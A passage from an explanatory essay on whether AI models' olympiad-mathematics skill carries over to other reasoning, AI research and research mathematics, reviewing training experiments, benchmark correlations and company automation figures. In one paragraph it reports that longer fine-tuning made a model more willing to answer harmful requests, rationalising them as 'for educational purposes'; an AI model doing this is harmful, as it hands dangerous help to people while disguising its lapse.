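| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting inventions) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

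The two copies were about equally good at AIME, but one had become a worse general assistant and the other a better one. To find out why, Huan and colleagues asked the models for a resignation email and counted the places where a trained model's next word ranked differently in the original model. They found 14 such places for the reinforcement-trained model and 158 for the fine-tuned one. Many of the 158 were words like "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", so the fine-tuned model had apparently learned to deliberate even on tasks as simple as writing an email.

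The raw scores are more trustworthy than the index, which divides by the base model's score and so explodes when that score is low. Almost nine tenths of the reinforcement-trained copy's average gain in other reasoning comes from the planning test, where a rise from 10.7 to 65.4 counts as a gain of 511%. Another team later measured the same base model at 54.3 on that test. Putting 54.3 in place of 10.7 cuts the index from about 80 to about 14. This is only a rough correction, since the two teams ran the test differently. (The paper's printed average for this group, 60.0, is also wrong, because the four scores average 51.0.)

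A base model may score low simply because it doesn't give its answers in the form the scoring program expects. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a base model that scored 13% on a standard mathematics test largely for this reason. Any training that teaches the format then looks like a large improvement in ability.

The index also becomes very large when a model has barely improved in mathematics. Huan and colleagues fine-tuned a third copy on short solutions without the long thinking, and its index for other reasoning was 741.5, even though it had got worse at coding and at the healthcare exams.

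The copy trained with reinforcement learning still gained about 11 points in coding and 15 in science from practice on mathematics alone. Skill did carry over, though much less than an index of 80 suggests.

### Later experiments

Even that result does not hold everywhere. A month before Huan's paper, *Breaking Barriers* (2025) reported that reinforcement learning on mathematics made models slightly worse at other tasks. After 100 training steps, accuracy had risen 1.74 points in mathematics and fallen 0.31 points outside it, and the gap widened with further training.

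The team that measured the higher planning score reran the experiment on two models. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, gave the mathematics problems from Huan's project to the same Qwen model and to Google's Gemma 3. These are some of the scores before and after reinforcement learning:

| Task | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
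| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

The same practice made Qwen better at science and planning and worse with tools, while Gemma got worse at science and planning and better with tools. The comparison is not quite even, because Gemma had already been trained as an assistant and Qwen had not, and Gemma gained so little in mathematics that there was not much to carry over. But Qwen's losses are direct evidence against Huan's account, because the same base model had stayed steady at following instructions in Huan's experiment.

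Cheng and colleagues suggest an explanation. On their account, reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model picks each of the strategies it already has. In a simplified mathematical model, they work out what happens on a new task if training continues to its limit. Let S be the strategies that work on the most training problems, with each problem counted according to how closely it resembles the new task, and let M be the strategies that work on the new task itself. The chance that the model picks a working strategy becomes

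P(S and M) / P(S),

where both probabilities are those of the model before training.

Suppose that a model uses strategy A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time, and that training on mathematics reinforces only A and B. The model's chance of picking B then rises from 30% to 30/80, or 37.5%, which helps on a task that needs B, but its chance of picking C falls from 20% to zero, which hurts on a task that needs C. Whether mathematics helps therefore depends on whether the other task needs the same strategies, and on which strategies the model favoured to begin with.

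Real training stops well short of this limit, but the team found some narrowing. On 240 questions, the average number of distinct approaches in a set of up to 16 attempts fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Still, about 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach missing from the original model's 16 attempts at the same question, though 16 attempts are too few to show whether such an approach was new or only rare.

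Two other papers dispute the contrast between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same Qwen model on about 20,000 worked solutions. Like Huan's team, they saw large gains in mathematics and little or negative change elsewhere after one pass through the data. Over longer training, scores outside mathematics typically dipped, recovered and passed their starting point. After eight passes, the model's scores had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% in coding, from 44.1% to 63.3% in science and from 64.2% to 68.9% in following instructions. Huan's team had stopped after one and a half passes, so it may have measured the bottom of the dip.

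The longer training also made the model more willing to answer harmful requests, which none of those scores measure. In its reasoning, the model would justify answering, for instance by stating that the request was "for educational purposes". Ren and colleagues also found that weaker models gained little or nothing from the same solutions and mainly learned to write at length.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, noticed that comparisons of reinforcement learning and fine-tuning usually give the two methods unequal amounts of data. In their setup, reinforcement learning makes eight attempts at every problem, while fine-tuning sees one correct solution. With that imbalance, fine-tuning a smaller Qwen model transferred worse to tasks outside mathematics. When they fine-tuned it on as many attempts as reinforcement learning used, about 138,000,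 it did about as well on those tasks. Some 98,000 of those attempts had wrong final answers, but including them still helped, perhaps because many of the steps were sound. When one tenth of the examples came from a stronger model, fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning. The team's explanation is that a larger collection contains more of the rare solution methods, which are useful on other tasks.

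So gains from fine-tuning, like those from reinforcement learning, can carry over to other tasks, and fine-tuning does not necessarily cause forgetting. Huan's experiment seems to have compared a reasonable run of reinforcement learning with a short, limited run of fine-tuning.

### Whether it has to be mathematics

Mathematics may not be a special source of general reasoning, since training on other material also helps. Ren and colleagues trained a model on worked solutions to Countdown, a toy arithmetic game, which raised its AIME score from 14.7% to 41.7%, its science score from 44.1% to 53.0% and its coding score from 37.5% to 43.8%. In all three areas, training on Countdown solutions with long thinking helped more than training on a varied set of real mathematics problems with the thinking removed. Training on coding solutions raised the model's AIME score to 60.3%, close to the 66.0%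 it reached by training on mathematics.

Other teams got similar results with other methods. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), a small model answered questions and learned from the feedback of a stronger teacher model. Training on questions about code or science generally improved its mathematics too, and the choice of teacher mattered more than the subject of the questions. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with a second model scoring the answers, improved mathematics and coding nearly as much as training on mathematics did.

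One result supports transfer from mathematics to other tasks. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared mathematics, coding, general reasoning and database queries as training subjects. Training on mathematics helped with all the others and produced the largest single improvement, 25.9 points on general reasoning. Mathematics was also the hardest subject to improve by training on the others, and training on database queries lowered it by 4 points. But these figures are changes in a statistically guaranteed minimum accuracy, which can differ from the changes in accuracy itself.

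Together, the experiments suggest that the skill that carries over is writing out long chains of steps, checking them and going back after a mistake. A model can learn this from mathematics, but apparently also from code or a number game.

Most of these experiments used models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters and practice problems with short answers. They don't show what months of training on olympiad proofs does to a model hundreds of times larger, which may already have the habits the small models learned. The only evidence for such models is their developers' statements and their scores.

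### The same methods in other sciences

OpenAI's team said in 2025 that nothing in its IMO system was very specific to the IMO. If so, similar methods should produce similar results in other subjects, and the other school olympiads are the closest tests of this.

*ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen recent models on thirteen exams in physics, chemistry and biology. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 29.45 out of 30 on the theory papers of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad. The best student scored 29.2, and the cutoff for a gold medal was 23.4. Those papers had been public for months before the model came out, so contamination of its training data may have raised its score. The 2026 papers are a cleaner test for Gemini 3 Flash, which dates from December 2025. It scored 28 out of 30 in physics and 50.35 out of 60 in chemistry.

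Results varied a lot even within a subject. The same model had a perfect score on the American physics olympiad but only 65% on a Nordic-Baltic one, and 60% on the Chinese chemistry olympiad. Chemistry was generally harder for the models because answers must give exact molecular structures, often as drawings, and a plausible description earns few marks. The olympiad medallists who marked some of the answers also noticed that models misread diagrams and lost track of long problems. Giving a model the same problem one part at a time raised its score in all 16 comparisons that the team shows. On one physics exam, GPT-5.5's score rose from 20.8 to 25.6 out of 30.

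AI models did most of the marking. Zhao and colleagues checked two of them against marking by medallists on the 2025 physics and chemistry exams, and the totals agreed to within a point. On the 2026 exams, however, a Gemini model marked all the answers, including those from other Gemini models.

These scores show that the models are good at physics exams, but not why. The companies don't say what they trained their models on. What a model learned from mathematics may have carried over to physics, or its makers may have run the same kind of training on thousands of physics problems. The second possibility would support OpenAI's claim about methods, but it would leave open whether mathematics itself helped.

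The evidence is easier to interpret for methods applied after training. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* describes a harness that took Kimi K3 to full marks on the IMO paper. In the developers' own runs on the 2026 physics, chemistry and informatics exams, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol each used the same harness and got full marks in physics and informatics, and about 97 out of 100 in chemistry.

The team used the same cycle of writing and reviewing in every subject but changed the tools that supported it. For mathematics, the final check was a Lean proof. The team also had physics problems translated into Lean, and another agent checked that the translation hadn't dropped a physical law or assumed the answer. Informatics solutions had to pass hidden test cases. Chemistry needed a reference library, which agents built beforehand from textbooks and older problems, because the team didn't trust the models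 to know enough. So a method from mathematics may carry over well to other subjects, but somebody has to build a new checker for each one, and sometimes a library.

These are all exams. Their questions are chosen to have answers, they have official solutions, and the work can be done in an afternoon. ScienceArena's medal comparisons in physics and chemistry use only theory scores, so they also leave out laboratory work. Success on these exams is evidence that the methods work on other exams of this kind.

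*Where and What to Reward?* also tested open-ended requests that have no correct answer. On these, rewards from an automatic checker stopped producing gains, whatever kind of request the model practised on. Further gains required a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers, and they grew as the practice requests became more open-ended. The form of reinforcement learning that greatly improved results in short-answer mathematics therefore doesn't extend to such work unless developers replace its central part, the reward, as DeepSeek did for proofs with its trained verifier.

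### Scores that rise together

A model's rank in mathematics is a decent predictor of its rank in other areas, such as coding. Epoch AI compared the rankings of models on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between two benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after the release of Gemini 3, looks for the pattern behind these correlations using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores on which the models differ most, then a second sum that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences, and so on. The first sum alone accounts for about half of all the variation between models, whereas many sums would matter if every benchmark measured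 something separate.

Every benchmark has a positive weight in this first sum, which Epoch AI calls general capability, and the weights are fairly even. A mock version of AIME has a weight of 0.28, graduate-level science has 0.30, and fixing bugs in real software has 0.23. FrontierMath's hardest tier, which contains research-level problems, has the lowest weight in the published list, at 0.19.

The second sum is only borderline significant. It has large positive weights on tasks in which a model acts over many steps, such as simulated office work (0.42) and operating a computer (0.35), and large negative weights on understanding video (−0.35), another visual test (−0.28) and FrontierMath's hardest tier (−0.26). A model with a high value is better at practical computer work, and worse at vision and very advanced mathematics, than its overall level would suggest. The five models with the highest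 values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and GPT-5 had the lowest.

The contrast with practical work applies only to research-level mathematics, which departs from the general trend. The mock AIME does not have a large weight in the second sum, so competition problems with short answers mostly follow that trend. The analysis also had to fill in missing scores with estimates from similar entries, which may make the models look more alike than they are.

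Benchmark scores can also correlate because of when models were released, much as shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmarks that cover many years look more closely related than they are among current models. It says this partly explains the high correlation between FrontierMath and METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete. A buyer choosing between two models from the same month therefore gets much less help from their mathematics scores than the 0.73 correlation suggests.

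The Claudiness post describes two explanations that would fit the same table of scores. In the "deep" explanation, models have one underlying ability, and anything that raises it raises every score. In the "contingent" explanation, abilities are separate, and the scores rise together because developers pay for progress on all of them at once. If the deep explanation is right, an olympiad gold would be evidence that a model had improved at other tasks too, but if the contingent one is right, it would mainly show that a company had spent money on mathematics.

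He takes the second sum as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on practical coding, and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as well. He thinks the large sums that developers spend on training material for particular industries are better evidence, since they would hardly need it if one ability determined performance on every task. But he notes that skills might transfer well between tasks even though the companies buy the material. A new benchmark of an unusual skill could help settle this if anyone outside the companies knew what their models had not been trained on.

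Pachocki's remarks on the OpenAI podcast in August 2025 fit the view that skill at mathematics does not necessarily carry over to other tasks. He said that benchmarks up to GPT-4 had "really just" measured "the rising of the tide", and that conversation, mathematics and research, which had once seemed about equally far off, had turned out to be "quite distinct capabilities". He also said that developers could now make models "disproportionately good at math".

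The person who set the target is conceding this point, which needn't contradict his later statement that mathematical reasoning transfers. Practice on mathematics can improve a model a great deal at mathematics and a little at everything else. But the more a company adds to the gain specific to mathematics, the less we can infer from its mathematics score about the general gain.

### Why the same score says more about a student

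The economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule found that human IMO contestants with higher scores went on to publish more mathematics and receive more citations. This is better evidence than a count of famous medallists because it compares contestants with each other. However, mathematical research is closely related to the contest, so the finding doesn't show whether scores predict success in other kinds of work.

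A test can work this well for students and badly for models, and a little arithmetic shows how. Suppose that a score is the sum of two parts, general ability g and practice on this kind of problem p, and that the two are unrelated. One contestant scores a point more than another. The best estimate of the difference in their general ability is then

Var(g) / (Var(g) + Var(p)) points,

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much each part differs from one contestant to the next.

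In an invented example, students' general ability has a standard deviation of 10 points and the effect of their practice has one of 5. The variances are 100 and 25, so an extra point on the test corresponds on average to 100/125, or 0.8, points of general ability. If the effect of practice instead has a standard deviation of 20, because some developers train their AI models heavily for the olympiad and others don't, its variance is 400 and the extra point corresponds to only 100/500, or 0.2, points. The extra point reflects less general ability in the second case because preparation varies more, even though the test is the same.

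Students' preparation differs too, but they all have the same few years at school and the same hours in a day, and a student who gets much more out of each practice problem than others is probably quick at learning in general. A developer, however, can give a model more practice in a month than a student could fit into a lifetime.

Students also keep learning after the contest. An IMO score partly predicts how much a seventeen-year-old will learn from the next ten years of study, and the contestants who did well in Agarwal and Gaule's data had gone through those years. A model's training usually ends before anyone uses it, so there is no later learning for its score to predict.

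Finally, nobody has to check whether an IMO medallist can also read a short passage and answer questions about it, and practising for the contest doesn't take that ability away. By contrast, Huan's fine-tuned model went from 13% to 52% on AIME while its score for answering questions about a passage fell from 10% to under 2%.

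## Whether skill at mathematics carries over to AI research

Pachocki most wants mathematical skill to carry over to AI research, and in April 2026 he said there was "definitely transfer" to it. OpenAI wants a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. The experiments on small models provide little evidence about transfer to AI research, since they tested coding, planning and science questions but no research.

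Pachocki's argument has to be pieced together from his interviews. Many of OpenAI's best researchers trained as mathematicians. Hard mathematics and AI research both require long thought towards a definite goal. When a problem takes a year to solve, what to do on the first day is open-ended, even if everyone knows what would count as a solution.

### Mathematicians who became AI researchers

Pachocki's remark supports transfer only if mathematicians make up a larger share of the best researchers than of all researchers, and he gave neither share. Suppose 400 of a company's 1,000 researchers trained as mathematicians, and so did 40 of its best 100. Its chief scientist could truthfully say that many of the best are mathematicians, but a mathematician there would have the same one-in-ten chance of being among the best as anyone else.

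The number of mathematicians at OpenAI may also partly reflect its leaders' belief that mathematics helps. Hiring can hide a real effect too. If a company hires people who are outstanding at either mathematics or engineering, those who are weak at mathematics will mostly be outstanding engineers, and they may do just as well as the mathematicians even if mathematics helps. A fair comparison would have to include people the company turned down.

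Even if mathematics graduates do well at AI research, their success wouldn't settle whether a model's skill at mathematics carries over. People who finish a mathematics degree may have had a talent for research to begin with. They also spend years learning to run experiments after they join an AI company, so their success shows at most that mathematics combines well with that later training.

### A definite goal

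Some AI research has a goal as definite as an olympiad problem's. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks Claude to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. According to Anthropic's description, quoted on the links page skybrian, Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. Anthropic sets the goal and the measure of success in advance. A model that is good at long searches for a proof might well be good at this too.

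Pachocki's best evidence about models, rather than people, comes from a talk he gave in August, *Jakub Pachocki - Automating Discovery* (2025). OpenAI had just entered a system in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals, a contest where programmers spend ten hours on one very hard problem. The system beat every finalist except the winner, who had found an approach it never considered. At the IMO that summer, OpenAI's model solved five problems but made no progress on the sixth, which also called for a new idea. Pachocki said that in both contests the models were "missing this one big insight".

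If insight is a single ability, models that learn to solve the hardest olympiad problems should also start having new ideas about AI. By April 2026 OpenAI had counted an IMO Problem 6 as solved, and Pachocki said its models had contributed some minor but quite impactful ideas to its research. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) summarises a November report from OpenAI on where its researchers thought the main ideas behind two recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers responsible for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited every main idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his idea worked well only after Codex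 suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for either model.

So new ideas have begun to appear in AI research too, but later and on a smaller scale than in mathematics, where OpenAI was by then claiming to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem. The lag may be shorter than it looks, because people tend to give themselves generous credit and the ideas behind a model released in September are probably many months older.

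### The first day of a year-long problem

An interviewer asked Pachocki whether reinforcement learning could do for medicine, law and finance what it had done for mathematics. He answered that tasks that are hard to evaluate have much in common with tasks that take very long. A mathematician with a year-long problem knows exactly what a solution is, but still has no obvious way to decide what to do on the first day. A model that learned to make that decision well in mathematics would therefore have learned something that every kind of research needs.

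This argument is good for research mathematics but weak for the olympiad. Students have an average of 90 minutes per problem, so they lose only minutes to a bad start. NVIDIA's system hardly had to choose where to start because it began with 384 proofs of every problem, whereas nobody can begin an AI research project with 384 large training runs.

Long problems also provide little feedback to learn from. In a working year of 2,000 hours, someone who solved problems at the pace of the IMO would find out about 1,300 times whether a solution was right, while someone with a year-long problem would find out once. Learning more often than that requires judging unfinished work, and Pachocki said that evaluating partial progress was one of the main things OpenAI still had to teach its models. Partial progress is also easier to judge in mathematics than in AI research. A lemma with a correct proof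 stays true even if it turns out to be useless, whereas an idea that improves a small AI model may do nothing for a large one.

Anthropic has tested something close to the first-day skill. According to gentic.news, it compared the next steps people took in research sessions with the steps its models suggested. The best model's suggestion beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. That would be fast progress on the skill in question, but the comparison is hard to make fairly because the record of a session shows where the human's step led but not where the model's would have.

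The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a stronger case than Pachocki does that the two fields are alike. In a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Patel argues that AI research is surprisingly similar to the kind of mathematics models now excel at, where great persistence turns up many fairly easy results that people have missed. On this view, a model doesn't need good taste. If there are a thousand modest improvements to find, it can try everything and keep what works. Whether this is right depends on how much time and computing power each attempt takes. A model can discard a bad lemma in seconds, but testing a bad training idea can take days on thousands of chips.

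### What the contest leaves out

Epoch AI divides the work of AI development into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. At the IMO, the Jury chooses the problems, and contestants have nothing to build or run. They can also assume that every problem has a solution within reach of a strong student, which helps them a lot and which researchers can't assume about their own problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) uses Epoch AI's phases to sort what OpenAI's coding agents wrote between January and August. Every kind of work grew over that period, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the total.

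Analysis in AI research also means judging noisy results, because deep learning is, as Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, puts it, "largely an experimental science". Suppose that a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and that a researcher tests each idea for improving it on 1,000 new questions. The standard error of each score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 1000) ≈ 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points.

If the researcher tests 20 ideas that do nothing at all, the best of them will appear, on average, to have raised the score by almost 3 points. A careful researcher expects this and repeats the test before telling anyone. Olympiad problems offer no practice at it, since a false proof doesn't become true in one attempt out of 20. (NVIDIA's system did face a similar trap when it kept the highest-rated of hundreds of failed proofs.)

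AI researchers also have to decide how to allocate computing power. Pachocki said in April that OpenAI reserves a large part of its computing for the methods it expects to scale best, even when spreading it over many small projects would bring quicker gains. He chooses between methods by asking whether OpenAI understands them, whether they will scale and whether later work can build on them. An IMO contestant's only comparable decision is how to divide four and a half hours among three problems.

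Then there is the code. An olympiad solution starts from a blank page, while most changes to an AI company's software must fit into a huge existing system that other people are changing at the same time. OpenAI updated its figures in November in a second report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) lists a few more of them. These are the rates at which agents succeeded without help:

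| Kind of task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Mathematical difficulty doesn't explain this order. Launching a training run takes little mathematics, yet the agents failed at it about two thirds of the time. Differences in task length may explain some of the gaps.

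### Measures of research work

Benchmarks are a poor guide to how much AI research is automated. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) both make this point and ask for data from inside the companies. Several companies have since published some, though they mostly did the measuring themselves.

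On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines an intern as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that were worth four to eight hours of human work. An AI agent classified the outcomes, and OpenAI left out the tasks whose outcome was uncertain. These interventions don't contradict the claim, because the definition allows for them, but they show how much the claim depends on the way OpenAI defines "intern".

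The November figures are higher. In October agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. OpenAI warns that researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over. At the success rates in the table, agents would succeed 52% of the time if half their tasks were monitoring and half were code for running models. If the share of monitoring rose to four fifths, they would succeed 68% of the time without having improved at all. Still, the researchers find the agents useful. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 preferred working with OpenAI's newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

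Ramez Naam, a writer who doubts that AI will soon improve itself explosively, drew a bleaker conclusion from the September data. His *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* estimates that OpenAI's agents reached 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 15 minutes. Even on shorter tasks, they succeeded without help just 86% of the time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, his November update, puts the 80% mark at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible requests, and at about 9 minutes for Google, which had published similar data.

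Fifteen minutes looks very short beside a perfect score on problems that students get 90 minutes each to solve, but part of the contrast comes from the success threshold. OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks, so the same kind of data would give a length of roughly two hours at a 50% threshold. Still, Naam has a good reason to prefer the stricter threshold, because research strings many tasks together. If an agent succeeds at each step 80% of the time and nobody corrects its failures, it completes ten steps in a row only 11% of the time.

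Anthropic instead measured how people and Claude divide the work. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it needs no human. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that 26% of Anthropic's AI development work had reached AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

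*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (凤凰网, 2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Anthropic was therefore using its own product to measure itself. Because the scale has only six levels, a modest improvement that moves many tasks from AL3 to AL4 can also look like a large one.

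A share of the work is not a gain in speed. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times as fast, and the rest stays as it was, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. Even if Claude's 26% took no time at all, research would go only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. (This treats the 26% as a share of working time, which is a simplification.) The index is therefore compatible with Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, which found no sustained doubling of the company's pace. But help with ordinary work can add up to more than full automation of a small part. If AI made 90% of the work 2.25 times as fast, the whole would go twice as fast.

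By November a doubling looked much closer. According to Naam, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's index of model capability had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Noahpinion quotes METR's guess that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, reports that Anthropic now says its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025.

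METR's judgement deserves some weight because it has criticised Anthropic's evidence before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by the company and found that Anthropic's staff survey on the use of AI provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions. But METR's newer estimate rests on data that outsiders can't see, and Naam complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling parts. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas think greater spending explains much of the acceleration.

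None of these figures clearly shows how good the agents' own research ideas are. According to Infobae, some OpenAI researchers said agents lack "research taste" and produce low-quality work that people must check before anyone builds on it at scale. But one researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

### Mathematics or coding practice

Practice at coding is a simpler explanation than skill at mathematics for the agents' usefulness to AI companies, so their usefulness doesn't show that mathematics made them useful. Asked in April whether OpenAI was on schedule for its research intern, Pachocki pointed first to the explosive growth of coding tools, and only then to results in mathematics and physics. In January 2026, research and infrastructure code was the largest category of work that OpenAI's agents did. Anthropic had concentrated on practical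 coding, and in Epoch AI's analysis its models were weaker at very advanced mathematics than their overall level would suggest. Yet METR attributes most of a large acceleration at Anthropic to AI.

Pachocki wrote in September that OpenAI could probably make its models better at mathematical research with more focus, but does not prioritise this because automated AI research and alignment research are more urgent. If practising mathematics were an efficient way to make a model better at AI research, that urgency would be a reason to do more of it. He may still expect some transfer, but his choice suggests that he expects more from direct practice at AI research.

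The table of success rates weakens the coding explanation, because writing code for the systems that run models has the lowest rate. The effects of practice in coding and in mathematics are also hard to separate. In the small-model experiments, training on code improved mathematics, and training on mathematics often improved coding. Companies developed much of their reinforcement learning on mathematics before applying it to agents, so mathematics may have contributed a great deal through these methods, even if further practice problems add nothing.

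An experiment could separate the effects of training on mathematics from those of training on coding. A developer would train four copies of one base model: one on mathematics, one on coding, one on both and one on neither. Each subject would get a fixed amount of training, and a copy that skipped a subject would train on everyday chat requests instead. All four would then get the same short course in using tools, so that no copy failed merely because it couldn't start a program. They would then work on the same unpublished AI research tasks with the same computing budget. Researchers who didn't know which copy had done the work would mark the engineering separately from the choice and interpretation of experiments.

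Call the success rates M for mathematics, C for coding, B for both and N for neither. The average effect of practice at mathematics is then

½ × [(M − N) + (B − C)].

Suppose N (neither kind of practice) is 20%, M (mathematics only) is 26%, C (coding only) is 40% and B (both) is 42%. Mathematics adds 4 points on average and coding adds 18. But a company whose models already practise coding would care most about the gain from adding mathematics, B − C, which is only 2 points. If Pachocki is right, mathematics should help most with choosing and interpreting experiments. If coding practice explains the gains, B should hardly differ from C on either mark.

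The experiment would be expensive. With 400 tasks per copy, experts would have to mark 1,600 pieces of research, and the standard error of the average effect in this example would still be about 2.3 points, so even a 4-point effect would be hard to tell from chance. The developer should also repeat the training several times, because two runs of the same training can turn out differently. Short tasks with automatic scores, like Anthropic's test of speeding up code, would be far cheaper. But they would mostly measure engineering, where coding practice is most likely to do best, and would miss the judgement that mathematics is supposed to teach.

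## How far olympiad problems are from research mathematics

In the summer of 2025, the OpenAI team whose model had just reached gold-medal level was cautious about whether olympiad skill carries over to research mathematics. Someone might expect it to, even if they doubt that mathematical skill carries over to AI research.

Olympiad contestants know that every problem has a short solution within their reach. Researchers have no such guarantee, because the statement they are trying to prove may be false, or true but far beyond current methods. In some cases, such as the continuum hypothesis about the sizes of infinite sets, the standard axioms can neither prove nor disprove the statement.

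In the Sequoia Capital interview, Alex Wei said that a real research breakthrough takes about a year of work, or 1,500 hours, compared with 1.5 hours for an olympiad problem. He thought the Millennium Prize Problems, which are worth $1 million each and had occupied whole fields for lifetimes, were "still very far away".

His own numbers suggested a shorter wait. Two years earlier, he said, developers were testing models on grade-school problems that take someone good at mathematics a couple of seconds. Going from 2 seconds to 90 minutes is a factor of 2,700. If progress had continued at that rate, the next factor of 1,000 would have taken

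2 years × log(1,000) / log(2,700) ≈ 1.75 years,

which puts year-long research problems in spring 2027. Problems that need 100,000 hours would have followed in spring 2028. The time a person needs is a crude measure of how hard a problem is for a machine, and few people would have bet on this line. It turned out to be too slow.

Olympiad problems differ from research in more than length. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Shurui Liu, a mathematician at Stanford, divides research into six stages: proposing a conjecture, solving it, checking the solution, understanding why it works, communicating it and applying it elsewhere. A contest tests little beyond the solving stage. Liu writes that "a good mathematician is not the same as a good problem solver". Contestants can also reuse techniques from old problems, whereas a technique that settles one research question often fails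 on the next.

Terence Tao gave a similar list in OpenAI's *Terence Tao and Mark Chen on AI and Mathematical Discovery* (2026), a public conversation from March. He already used AI to search the literature and prove routine lemmas, but had not found it useful at the deepest level, when he was working out how to solve a problem. Noam Brown, of OpenAI's olympiad team, said in 2025 that coming up with good problems was still a challenge for models, though he saw no fundamental barrier. He added that even writing an IMO question takes mathematicians a lot of work.

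### Erdős's list and First Proof

The first research problems that models solved were a lot like olympiad problems. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed about a thousand questions, which Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. In October 2025 OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved ones. Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. "Open" on his site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed.

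In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro wrote proofs for several of the problems, and Harmonic's software translated the proofs into Lean. But one of the problems, #397, turned out to be Problem 3 from the first day of China's 2012 IMO team selection test. Another, #728, was open, though Liu calls it minor and says known methods were enough to solve it.

The #397 case is embarrassing as a research claim. It also shows that the border between contests and research is blurred, since a problem listed as open had already appeared in an exam for teenagers. A model that is good at olympiads should be able to solve such problems, and Erdős's list had plenty of them. By March, Tao counted perhaps 20 or 30 problems that AI tools had solved with little human supervision, nearly all from a "long tail" that hardly anyone had tried. He said AI had not really helped with the ones that mathematicians had worked on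 for decades. Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia went through 700 of Erdős's problems and solved four open ones on its own.

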